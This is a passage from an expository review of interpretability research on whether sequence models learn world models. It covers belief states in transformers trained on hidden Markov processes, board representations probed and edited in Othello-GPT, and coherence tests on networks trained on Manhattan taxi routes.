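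A transformer layer has two parts, attention and a small feed-forward network. Attention adds together contributions from the current and earlier positions, each multiplied by a non-negative weight. The feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. In networks trained on Mess3, attention started from the belief an observer would have without any evidence and added a separate correction for each symbol. The corrections were smaller for symbols further back, and in one version of the process, each further step back multiplied a symbol's influence by 0.55, as the theory predicted.

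The two-state process shows why adding corrections is only an approximation. A single "1" raises the probability of A from 0.50 to 0.68, a correction of 0.18. One step later, the correction for that symbol has shrunk to 0.15, because the process may have changed state again. After two "1"s, adding the corrections gives 0.50 + 0.18 + 0.15 = 0.83, while Bayes' rule gives 0.78. After four "1"s, the sum is 1.04, which is impossible for a probability, while Bayes' rule gives 0.84. In the trained networks, the feed-forward part made up the difference by stretching and compressing the pattern left by attention until it closely matched the correct beliefs. Piotrowski and colleagues do not fully explain how it does this, and their formula for attention becomes less accurate when each symbol is strong evidence about the hidden state.

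Their most convincing evidence comes from a case where the theory predicts failure. If the hidden state usually changes at each step, a symbol that favours a state at one step counts against it at the next. The correction therefore has to alternate in sign, which a single set of non-negative attention weights cannot do. As predicted, a network with one set of weights represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions, and adding a second set solved the problem.

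These single-layer networks contain nearly correct beliefs but do not simulate the hidden process. Their attention can read only the symbols at earlier positions, not the beliefs calculated there, so they have to work out each belief from scratch by a direct mapping from the symbols. Transformers with more layers could pass partial beliefs from one position to another, so they may work differently. But an accurate belief at every step, like an accurate position for the hidden ball in Pong, does not show that a network computes each belief from the previous one.

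### From small networks to language models

Large language models can learn to predict a hidden Markov process from a long enough prompt. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six openly available models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 processes. They designed most of these processes so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The models' predictions improved over the first 5,000 to 10,000 letters and then levelled off. From that point, linear probes could recover the correct beliefs from the activations. For each model and process, the best layer gave an R² between 0.83 and 0.99.

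These scores are weaker evidence than they look, because a belief depends mostly on the last few letters, which the activations are likely to record anyway. For most types of process, probes also scored surprisingly well when the models were given letters drawn independently at random, with no hidden process behind them. Comparisons between conditions are more informative. Sequences from the real process usually gave better scores than random ones. For two of the four types of process, the activations also predicted the beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities did, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the probe was just reading the model's next-letter prediction.

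Balcells and colleagues also changed the activations at the last ten letters to match a different belief, and the models' predictions moved towards what that belief implied. Inserting a random belief did not have this effect. However, changing a belief usually changes the next-letter probabilities too, so the models might have used only the information about those probabilities. When the researchers made changes that left the next-letter probabilities the same, they detected effects in later layers but could not establish whether the extra information affects predictions of later letters.

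Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, compared one language model's activations with the intermediate results of several algorithms. When they replaced these results with those from another sequence, the model's predictions changed most reliably for an algorithm that combines only the last few symbols. They concluded that language models use such approximations rather than optimal step-by-step inference.

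The two papers conflict less than they appear to. An algorithm that uses only recent symbols can still produce nearly the correct belief, because older symbols affect that belief less. Balcells and colleagues' results are consistent with this. For a typical process, one of their models was as accurate as an ideal observer who could see only the last three to five symbols. Neither paper shows a model updating one belief to get the next.

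Dai and colleagues also give a clear example of information that a network contains but does not use. A probe could accurately read the correct belief from OLMo-2-1B, which predicted these sequences less well. But replacing all the activations at a given layer and position with those from another sequence did not shift the model's prediction to the one implied by the belief for that other sequence.

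All these prompts are strings of arbitrary letters. To get closer to ordinary language, Jerpelea (2026), in *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, had a language model write text while he added one of eight unrelated patterns to its activations. At each token (a word or piece of a word), the pattern usually stayed the same and otherwise changed to one of its two neighbours on a ring. He then trained a small transformer on the text. An ideal observer who knew the whole procedure could identify the current pattern 76% of the time, and a probe on the small transformer could do so 58% of the time.

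The probe recovered the ideal observer's beliefs with an R² of 0.49. But it also reached 0.41 on a control network trained on text where the pattern could change to any other pattern. Most of the score therefore comes from recognising how each pattern affects the text, and only the difference of 0.08 reflects what the network learned about the order of the patterns. This difference disappeared before the first change in each document, where knowing the order doesn't help.

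The evidence from ordinary text is much weaker, because nobody knows the true hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) found 13 groups of features in the language model Gemma-2-9B whose activity formed a triangle or a tetrahedron, as beliefs about three or four states would. In five groups, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed this test. But describing a position in a triangle takes two independent numbers, and two numbers often predict better than one even if they have nothing to do with beliefs. Levinson describes the findings as preliminary.

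### What prediction cannot determine

Even a perfect predictor may not have found the true latent causes, because different hidden processes can generate exactly the same observations. For example, consider an alternative to the two-state process above. Its states emit "1" with probabilities of 0.775 and 0.325 instead of 0.8 and 0.3, and its chance of changing state depends partly on the symbol just emitted. With suitable values for those chances, every possible sequence has the same probability under both processes. After a single "1", an observer who assumes the original process gives its first state a probability of 0.68, while one who assumes the alternative gives that process's first state a probability of 0.70. Both observers expect another "1" with probability 0.64.

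The belief about the twin is always (b − 0.05)/0.9, where b is the belief about the original. A linear probe that can recover one can therefore recover the other equally well, so it cannot show which states the network represents. Knowing that the symbols do not influence the hidden state would rule out the twin, but this cannot be learned from the sequences.

Prediction can at most determine which differences between histories matter for the future. A perfect predictor must eventually treat two histories differently if they give different probabilities to some later sequence. Otherwise it doesn't need to distinguish them, even if their causes were different. Suppose a box prints random bits. It might toss a coin for each bit, or it might print the position of a switch that moves at random. The output would look the same either way, but jamming the switch would make the box print the same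 bit over and over. Networks may also keep less information than perfect prediction requires, and a later section describes some that keep only what they need to identify the legal next moves.

Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained networks on sequences that no finite-state hidden Markov process can generate, but that an observer can predict by tracking only three numbers. These numbers are not probabilities of hidden states. Linear regression recovered them accurately from the activations of trained transformers and recurrent networks, but not from those of untrained networks. It recovered beliefs about an ordinary hidden Markov process that approximated the same data much less accurately. The networks therefore seem to have learned a compact summary of what the past implies about the future, which need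 not correspond to any list of causes.

A similar limit applies to networks that try to separate several independent causes, such as the speed of a ball and the roughness of the floor. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that networks cannot separate such causes from unlabelled observations alone, without inductive biases in both the model and the data. This is because, as noted earlier, a model written in terms of mixtures such as a = (v + r)/√2 and b = (v − r)/√2 fits the observations as well as one written in terms of speed v and roughness r, and there are infinitely many such mixtures. Their experiments agreed with the theory, since without labels there seemed to be no reliable way to pick out the models that had separated the causes well.

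Transformers have an inductive bias towards representing independent hidden causes separately. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues, 2026), each token combined the outputs of five independent hidden processes, though nothing in the training data indicated this. Representing a joint belief about all five processes would take 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take only two each, or 10 in total. After training, 11 dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the network's activations, and the five beliefs occupied nearly separate parts of that space.

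The researchers then replaced some tokens with random ones, so that separate beliefs were no longer enough for the best predictions. The networks still learned a representation with about 10 dimensions first, and those trained with a lot of noise expanded it only later in training. This bias could help a network recover real causes if they are independent, but mislead it if they are not.

Extra information, such as how the causes change over time, can also make them recoverable. Suppose the ball's speed has a correlation of 0.2 with its value in the previous video, while the floor's roughness has a correlation of 0.9. Speed in one video then doesn't help predict roughness in the next. But a in one video has a correlation of (0.2 − 0.9)/2 = −0.35 with b in the next, so a and b can't be the independent causes. This would not work if speed and roughness were equally persistent, because the correlation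 would then be zero.

*Interventions*, such as laying a carpet, also help if the learner knows, or can reasonably assume, that each one affected only one cause.

Observations from *several environments* can help in the same way. Suppose the floors in a second laboratory vary twice as much in roughness as those in the first, while the speeds vary as before. Speed and roughness are still independent, but a and b now have a correlation of −0.6. This comparison assumes that the causes produce the videos in the same way in both laboratories. If the second laboratory also used a different camera, the learner would have to work out which differences came from the floors and which from the camera.

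## Othello: reading and editing a board inside a language model

A record of the moves in a board game is also a sequence with a hidden cause. The position of the pieces determines which moves can come next, but the record does not show it. Such a position has far more possible states than the hidden Markov processes above, yet anyone who knows the rules can work it out exactly. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, used the game of Othello to find out whether a network that sees only the moves learns to represent the board. (Three of these researchers, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, later wrote the 2025 definition of a world model described earlier.)

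In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each new disc must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so working out the current board from a list of moves takes some calculation.

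The network, Othello-GPT, is a transformer with eight layers, each with 512 activations per position. Its input is a list of squares such as D3 or C5, and an arbitrary token represents each of the 60 playable squares. Nothing in the input indicates which squares are next to each other, or that there are two players or a board. Li and colleagues trained the network to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves. Since the moves were random, the best it could do was assign equal probability to every legal move.

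On new games, the network's top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check whether it had memorised sequences, Li and colleagues trained another network without the games that open with C5, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate was almost as low, at 0.02%.

They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes misread at least 20% of squares in every layer. Non-linear probes with one hidden layer misread only 1.7% in the network's seventh layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe misread 26.2% in that layer. This comparison matters because even random weights preserve some information about the moves, and a probe might calculate the board from that information by itself.

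The comparison does not fully remove that worry, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) also raises. Training might have arranged the list of moves so that the probe can calculate the board more easily, without the network ever calculating it.

### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues therefore edited the activations. Suppose it is Black's turn, A1 is empty, B1 holds a white disc and C1 holds a black one. Black can play A1, because this traps the disc on B1. If the disc on B1 were black, there would be nothing to trap, and A1 would be illegal unless some other line allowed it. So if the network uses its representation of the board, changing B1 to black in the activations should stop it from predicting A1. The procedure had four steps:

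1. Run the network on an unfinished game as far as the fourth layer, and use the probe to read the board from the activations at the latest move.
2. Choose a disc and adjust the activations until the probe reads the other colour. Each adjustment is x′ = x − α ∂L/∂x, where x is the activations, L is the probe's error measured against the *edited* board, and α sets the size of the step. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust weights, but here all the weights stay fixed.
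3. Run the next layer, then edit its activations in the same way, and continue to the last layer. A single edit is not enough, because each layer also draws on unedited activations from earlier moves. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the original disc.
4. If the edited board has N legal moves, take the network's N most probable moves. Count the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

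In 1,000 test cases, the average error was 0.12. Each mistake counts twice, because every illegal move in the top N replaces a legal one. An average of 0.12 therefore means about six wrong moves per hundred boards. The network's original predictions, scored against the edited boards, had an average error of 2.68.

Another 1,000 cases used edited boards that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The average error in these cases was 0.06, compared with 2.59 without the edit. No game in the training data could have led to these boards, so the network could not have stored the right answers for them. The later layers must therefore apply something like the rules of legal play to whatever board the activations contain.

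These edits are strong evidence because the researchers could say in advance exactly which moves should become legal or illegal. A random disturbance would probably make the network's predictions worse, but would hardly ever make them right for a specific different board. Decoding alone can't provide this evidence. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a probe can read the board even from a single-layer Othello network, but that only deeper networks use the board to make predictions.

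### "Mine" and "yours"

Because their linear probes failed, Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially non-linear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the probes had failed because they were trained to predict whether a disc was black or white, whereas Othello-GPT represents whether it belongs to the player whose turn it is. When they labelled squares "mine", "yours" and "empty", linear probes classified more than 99% of them correctly in the later layers, compared with about 75% for "black", "white" and "empty".

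Simple algebra explains the difference. Let s be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is. The product m = st is 1 for "mine" and −1 for "yours". If the activations contain m, a probe must calculate s = mt to recover the colour, but a linear probe cannot multiply two activations together. It can still tell empty squares from occupied ones. About 53% of the squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that recognised these and guessed the colour of every disc would be right for about 53 + 47/2, or 76%, of squares, which is very close to what Nanda and colleagues measured.

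Representing pieces as "mine" and "yours" also suits the task. Both players follow the same rules, so the network needs only one set of rules for legal moves, whereas it would need two if it represented pieces as black and white.

A failed probe may therefore mean that the network encodes the state in different terms from the researcher's, not that it lacks the state. Conversely, a researcher who tries enough descriptions will probably find one that a probe can read, so a description found by searching needs a separate test. Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by editing the represented board. To change a disc from "yours" to "mine", they added the probe's direction for "mine" on that square to the activations in every layer. The average error was 0.10, compared with 2.72 without the edit. Removing a disc from the board gave a lower error of 0.02.

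This result also answers the worry that the probe, rather than the network, calculates the board, because a weighted sum is too simple to work out which discs have changed colour over a long game. The added direction also cannot determine by itself which moves are legal, because the same direction for "B1 is mine" has to make different moves legal depending on the other discs. The network must therefore combine it with the rest of the board.

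There is also some evidence that the representation reflects the board's geometry. A linear probe for the whole board has 192 directions, one for each combination of the 64 squares and three states. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2026) showed that these directions can be built from a code for each square and a code for each state. About 60% of the squares with the most similar codes were neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares, measured in rows and columns, explained 54% of the variation in their codes' similarity, compared with 24% when the researchers replaced the network's activations with random codes for the same boards.

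Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself combines squares and states in this way. They report almost no errors when editing several discs at once, but they tried many combinations of edit strengths for each test case. The result shows that some combination usually works, which is weaker than showing that strengths fixed in advance work.

### A collection of local rules

These results don't show how the network calculates the board. Nanda and colleagues point out that Othello-GPT cannot replay a long game as a person would, placing one disc at a time and turning over the trapped ones. Each layer of a transformer can use only what lower layers have calculated about earlier moves, so Othello-GPT's eight layers allow at most eight successive updates, while a game can have 60 moves. The network has to use shortcuts, like the single-layer transformers that calculated beliefs directly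 from past symbols.

In 2024, Lin and colleagues examined individual neurons in Othello-GPT to see what these shortcuts were. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) describes one example, a neuron in an early layer. If A4 was just played and B4 and C4 are occupied, the neuron shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule applies only to these squares and is sometimes wrong, because it doesn't depend on what colour the discs on B4 and C4 were. Later layers then correct the mistake. Other neurons respond to specific arrangements of discs that make a particular move legal. Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the network had learned many independent rules of this kind, although they could not rule out that it had also learned a single concise algorithm.

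Singh and colleagues tested this idea more systematically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicted its activation from at most four successive questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth layer, these trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The team then switched off the neurons that responded to one arrangement of discs that makes a move legal, and measured how the move's probability changed on boards with that arrangement and on boards where a different arrangement made the same move legal. For squares outside the centre, the probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of cases with the first arrangement and 8% of cases with a different one.

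So the rules have real and fairly specific effects, but in most cases the network still gave the move a substantial probability after losing the relevant neurons. More than half the neurons in the layer did not fit short rules, and some of these may take part in more general calculations. Singh and colleagues cite Maar (2025), who found circuits that pass changes of ownership from one move to later ones and do not consist of local rules. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) describes attention combining a part of the board calculated at an earlier move with the latest change. This is closer to updating a state, although the analysis covers only certain inputs.

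The network doesn't always need the whole board. Nanda and colleagues checked which layer first contained the complete correct board and which first contained the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end. By then, most empty squares are legal moves, so a simpler calculation may be enough. But editing the network's internal board late in the game still changed its predictions correctly, with an average error of 0.112. The network therefore seems to use the board alongside other ways of finding legal moves.

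Othello-GPT also becomes more likely to make mistakes as the game goes on. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) found that the total probability the network gives to illegal moves reached 7.1% at move 58. A program that calculated the board exactly would give them zero probability. Approximate rules could produce this pattern, but so could a general method that the network had learned imperfectly.

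### Whether the rules add up to a model of the board

If the local rules together compute the board correctly, it seems right to say that the network has a model of the board's *state*. The 2025 definition by Li and colleagues does not restrict how a network computes the state that a probe reads from its activations. The rules also differ from a lookup table covering every sequence of moves, because a limited number of rules can handle an enormous number of new games.

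The separate rules for separate squares are also not very surprising. A transformer processes the whole board in a fixed number of layers and cannot loop over the squares one at a time, as an ordinary program would, so even if it had learned the general rule about trapping discs, it would probably need many copies of it.

It is harder to tell whether the network has a model of the *rules*. Someone who understands trapping can apply it along a line where they have never seen it happen, but a collection of local rules should fail there. The experiment that left out the C5 opening does not test this, because games with other openings still contain nearly every local arrangement of discs, including moves on C5 itself. A network that had learned only local rules would pass too. A better test would remove every game in which, for example, a move on A4 traps the discs on B4 and C4, while keeping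 similar captures elsewhere. If the network then handled the missing capture correctly, it would have learned something more general than local rules.

Networks trained on more than one game offer some indirect evidence that the board state is represented at least partly separately from the rules that update it. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on mixtures of ordinary Othello and variants. In one variant, only the outermost trapped discs change colour, and in another, trapped discs disappear. Probe directions from ordinary Othello could be used to edit the network's internal board in a variant almost as well as directions from the variant itself. The networks thus use much the same representation of the board under different rules.

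Two later sections cover other tests of coherence: whether an Othello network treats a position the same way regardless of the moves that led to it, and what such a network carries over when researchers fine-tune it on a new task.

### When edits mislead

Editing activations can also make a network appear to use an algorithm when it does not. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied a common test for whether a network uses a particular algorithm. The researcher chooses an intermediate result that the algorithm would calculate, then trains a reversible function, called an alignment map, to rearrange the network's activations so that one part of them should correspond to that result. They then replace that part with its value from a different input and check whether the output changes as it would if the network used the algorithm.

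Sutter and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, if the map can be as complicated as the researcher likes, this test can succeed for any algorithm and any network that solve the task. The most important assumptions are that every layer preserves all the information about the input, and that suitable activations in any layer can produce any output. The map can then identify the input from the activations, calculate whatever the algorithm would have calculated, and convert the result into activations that give the required answer. In that case, the map performs all the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

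This can happen in practice too. One of their tasks was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm under test first works out the order in which the names appear. With a flexible non-linear map, it appeared to fit language models with random weights perfectly, though these models cannot do the task. With a linear map, the fit was close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

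This objection applies less to Li and colleagues' original Othello edits, even though they used a non-linear probe. Sutter and colleagues trained their maps to make the edited network produce the right output. Li and colleagues trained their probe only to read the board and then checked how the edits changed the predicted moves, so the edits could easily have failed. They used the results only to choose settings such as the layer at which to start. Later edits with fixed linear directions also succeeded, which leaves even less room for the probe to perform computation that is then credited to the network.

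Another useful check is how well an edit works on new cases. Sutter and colleagues tested a map on names absent from its training data, and it performed badly. The Othello edits, however, worked on boards that no game could produce.

Chawla and colleagues, who like Nanda and colleagues added a direction in all eight layers, warn that doing so may change more than is necessary. Such an edit shows that the network can use the board, but not which layers normally do so. Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2026), in *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, add that directions from a separately trained probe may not match those that matter for the network's predictions. They instead adjust the activations directly to make a chosen continuation more likely. This may control a network more reliably, but it would be a poor test for an internal board because the edit is chosen for its effect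 on the output.

An edit can also fail because of the method used to make it. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar, in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, edited the board inside a transformer trained on chess games. Edits with ordinary linear probes succeeded 88% of the time, compared with only 41% for edits based on sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features without using labels. Anyone who had tried only sparse autoencoders might have concluded that the network made little use of its board.

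### Tracking a state and understanding it

Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, accept that networks may track states and the rules by which they change, but deny that this amounts to human-like understanding. Their main example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. When the input is 641 dominoes, one particular domino elsewhere never falls. A model that tracks every domino supports only the explanation that its neighbours never fell either. The better explanation is that 641 is prime, which is not recorded in any list of standing and fallen dominoes.

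They make a similar point about mathematical proofs, where a person can check that every step is valid without seeing why the proof takes those steps. Their third example is Niels Bohr's theory that electrons in an atom can occupy only certain orbits. Someone could picture the orbits without knowing that Bohr proposed them to explain why atoms emit light only at particular frequencies.

In Othello, the equivalent might be knowing that a disc in a corner can never change colour, because no line through the corner has squares on both sides of it. This fact explains much of how good players play. A network could track every corner disc correctly without representing the general fact, and editing one disc would not show whether the network represents it.

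A defender of world models could reply that these models may also contain abstract facts, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any fact can count as part of the state, the claim that a network has a world model explains less and is harder to refute. The warning is fair, but researchers can avoid the problem by naming the abstract fact in advance and testing for it, as they did with the colour of a disc.

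*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) is more favourable, citing Othello-GPT as an example of a system that learns an internal model of a game's board and rules. This disagreement is partly about the meaning of a word, as was the earlier one over whether language models know anything. But the evidence for a model of the rules is also weaker than the evidence for a model of the board. The edits show that Othello-GPT represents the board and uses that representation to choose legal moves. They only change an existing position, so they don't test whether the network can work out the next one.

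## Manhattan taxi routes: inferring a map from the routes a model produces

Editing a network's internal board shows how the network uses one position, but not whether its predictions about different positions are consistent with each other. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to test this using only a network's outputs. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions in Manhattan and checked whether the networks' routes were consistent with a single street map.

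The true map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets joining them. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of turns such as "N" or "SW", followed by an end marker. It does not name the intersections in between. The researchers made three sets of routes and trained a separate network on each:

- *Shortest paths*: 2.9 million routes, each the shortest between the start and end of a real taxi ride.
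- *Noisy shortest paths*: 31 million routes, each the shortest after random changes to the lengths of the streets, to imitate traffic.
- *Random walks*: 91 million routes that start at a random intersection and take a random street at every step. The place where a walk ends counts as its destination.

All three networks did very well by the usual standards. Given new pairs of origins and destinations, they produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time, and the shortest-paths network found the true shortest route in 97% of cases. The networks' top prediction for the next turn was almost always legal. Linear probes predicted the current intersection from the networks' activations with at least 91% accuracy.

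### Comparing histories instead of scoring turns

A model's ability to produce legal next turns is weak evidence that it has a map, because many intersections allow the same turns. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, even though it keeps no record of the game.

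Their alternative uses the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Let L(h) be the set of all continuations, of any length, that the rules allow after a history h. The theorem implies that two histories h₁ and h₂ lead to the same state exactly when L(h₁) = L(h₂). Histories that lead to the same state allow the same continuations because only the current state determines what can follow. The theorem also counts states that allow the same continuations as one state, because no continuation could distinguish them.

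A network that has recovered the map should accept the same continuations after two routes that end at the same intersection and have the same destination, which Vafa and colleagues call *compression*. If the routes differ in either respect, it should accept different continuations, which they call *distinction*. Since a transformer gives every turn some probability, they count a turn as accepted if its probability is above 1%.

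Suppose a two-way street runs from west to east through four junctions, A, B, C and D, and every taxi starts at A. The legal turns are east at A, west at D, and both at B and C. Because B and C allow the same next turns, distinguishing them requires looking two turns ahead. The sequence "east, east" is legal from B but runs off the map from C.

Now take a network that starts by going east and then always reverses its last turn. Its next turn is always legal, because a taxi on this street can always go back. But it fails both tests:

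- *Compression*: "east" and "east, east, west" both end at B. The network accepts only west after one and only east after the other, so it treats one place as two.
- *Distinction recall* is the share of truly distinguishing continuations that the network also accepts after one history and rejects after the other. "East" ends at B and "east, east" ends at C, but the network accepts the same continuations after both. It misses every difference, so its recall is 0.
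- *Distinction precision* is the share of the differences found in the network's predictions that are real. "East, east, east, west" also ends at C. Unlike after "east", the network now rejects west, although west is legal at both B and C. Its precision is 0.

Real networks can learn a similar bias. Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues trained a transformer on random walks through small grids in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models* (2025). When the model was given only two or three steps, it was strongly biased towards reversing the last one, and all its predictions were legal.

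### Scores and forced detours

Vafa and colleagues also tested the networks with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the network's choice with a random legal turn, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. They ran the same tests on two Othello networks, one trained on championship games and the other on random legal games. The table gives all scores as fractions, where 1 is perfect.

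| Training data | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Success, 1% detours | Success, 10% detours | Success, 50% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Championship Othello | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
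| Random Othello | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Without detours, the shortest-paths network succeeded 99% of the time. With a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, it succeeded 69% of the time. Its routes have about 39 turns, so roughly 0.99³⁹, or 68%, of them would have no detour. A single detour therefore seems usually to have been enough to make it fail.

In the detour test, the researchers changed turns without closing any streets. The random-walks network performed well until detours replaced 75% of its turns. Its success then fell to 74%, or to 51% when the researchers always chose the legal turn to which it gave the lowest probability. MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) wrongly describes the test as closing 1% of the streets, and overstates the result by reporting that detours made all the navigation networks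 fail.

The shortest-paths network's low distinction recall is partly due to the test. Even a perfect predictor of shortest paths would give almost no probability to a legal turn in the wrong direction, so it would reject many legal continuations. Detours are a fairer test because they only require the network to find a route from an unexpected place.

The random-walks network's compression score of 0.50 also exaggerates its problems. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 complete continuations and counted the pair as a failure if the network rejected any turn in any of them. If each continuation has 50 turns, each pair has 1,500 chances to fail. A network that wrongly rejected one turn in 2,000 would pass only 0.9995¹⁵⁰⁰, or 47%, of the time. With continuations of a single turn, the network scored 100%.

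The scores also depend on the threshold. Lowering it from 1% to 0.01% raised compression to 0.79 and left distinction recall at 0.97. Lowering it further to 0.0001% raised compression to 0.99 but cut recall to 0.11, because the network then accepted almost anything. Vafa and colleagues are right that no threshold makes the network perfect, but at 0.01% it comes much closer to a coherent map than the headline score suggests.

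The Othello network trained on random games is the one whose internal board representation researchers had read and edited. Its compression score of 0.98 means it nearly always treats a position the same way regardless of the moves that led to it. The score is mainly evidence about openings, because random games rarely reach the same position later on.

Large language models of the time failed in similar ways. GPT-4 solved all the seating puzzles it was given. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements possible, it usually accepted some further clue after one set and rejected it after the other. As a result, its compression score was only 0.21.

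### The map drawn from the routes

To show what was wrong, Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a street map from 6,400 of the random-walks network's routes. Their algorithm kept the real intersections and used real streets wherever it could. When a route took a turn that did not exist, the algorithm added a false street of up to half a mile to the intersection that let the route continue longest. The map had streets that left an intersection in one direction and led in another, and others that would have needed flyovers.

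The researchers then took routes from the true map and mislabelled random turns, so that as many routes contained errors as in the network's output. The map drawn from these routes was much closer to the true map than the one drawn from the network's routes. This is good evidence that the network's errors were not isolated, but it does not show that the network's own map contained the false streets.

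Suppose a network has the correct map of the four-junction street but loses track of the taxi's position, and predicts turns for B when the taxi is at C. "East, east" would then take the taxi to D and off the map. To fit this route, the algorithm might draw an "eastbound" street from D back to A. The reconstruction therefore cannot show whether the network has a bad map or tracks the taxi's position badly.

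### Why random walks gave a better map

Shortest paths leave out most of what a driver could do. They rarely show turns away from the destination, and never show how to recover from one. In a random walk, the taxi can take any street that leaves its current intersection, so the best way to predict the next turn is to know where the taxi is and which streets leave from there. Vafa makes the same point about Othello in MIT's article, saying that random players make bad moves that champions avoid, so their games show the full range of legal moves.

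Network size and the amount of training data probably aren't the main reason the random-walks network did better than the shortest-paths network, although it was much larger and was trained on 31 times as many routes. The noisy-shortest-paths network was as large as the random-walks network and processed more turns in total, because it went through its 31 million routes five times, but it did no better than the shortest-paths network.

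Baumgartner and colleagues made a more controlled comparison, using transformers of the same size, each trained on a million examples. The network trained on random walks developed a map-like representation, from which a linear probe could read a junction's coordinates with an R² of about 0.93. From the eighth of its twelve layers on, it could complete loops of four or more steps even after the researchers erased the activations for all past directions. Networks trained to find shortest paths depended on those directions in every layer. Further training on random walks helped one of them generalise but did not remove this dependence. However, the tasks differed as well as the routes, because the shortest-path networks did not have to predict the walks that introduced each grid.

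In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested chess networks against an opponent that chose legal moves to make an illegal reply as likely as possible. After familiar openings, the opponent forced an illegal move in 97% of games against a network trained on 10 million random games, but in under 40% against one trained on 16 million human games. For the network trained on human games, the rate rose to 86% when each player began with 30 random moves. A network trained on human games can therefore seem more reliable in familiar positions than it is in unfamiliar ones, but training on random games did not produce a network that reliably followed the rules either.

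### Retesting the networks

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression and succeeded 85% of the time with random detours at 75% of turns. The evaluation also changed, so these figures are only roughly comparable with the originals, but they suggest that incomplete training probably caused some of the original failures.

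They also trained a transformer so that a small additional network could predict its next internal state from its current state and the next turn. This encourages the transformer to keep everything relevant about the past in its current state. Compression rose to 0.71 and success with detours to 95%, and the few false streets in the reconstructed map were mostly local. But the two measures do not always agree. Another training method, JTP, scored only 0.32 on compression but had 87% success with detours, slightly better than the ordinary transformer.

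Balogh and Jelasity object to the threshold in the compression and distinction tests, and to requiring exact recovery, which according to theory no learner can guarantee from examples alone. They instead searched for any legal sequence after which a network predicts an illegal move. All 24 of their chess networks made such errors, although those trained on the most data chose legal moves at least 99.75% of the time in ordinary test games. Forcing the least likely legal moves, as Vafa and colleagues did, exposed errors about as often as forcing random moves, so handling detours correctly is not very strong evidence that a model is sound. Their search needs no threshold, but one illegal move is a poor measure of how much of the rules a network has learned.

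### A faithful map and a lost taxi

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found a faithful map in the activations of the large random-walks network. They averaged the activations for each intersection, then identified the taxi's position on new rides by finding the closest average. This method was right at least 90% of the time for 99.6% of intersections.

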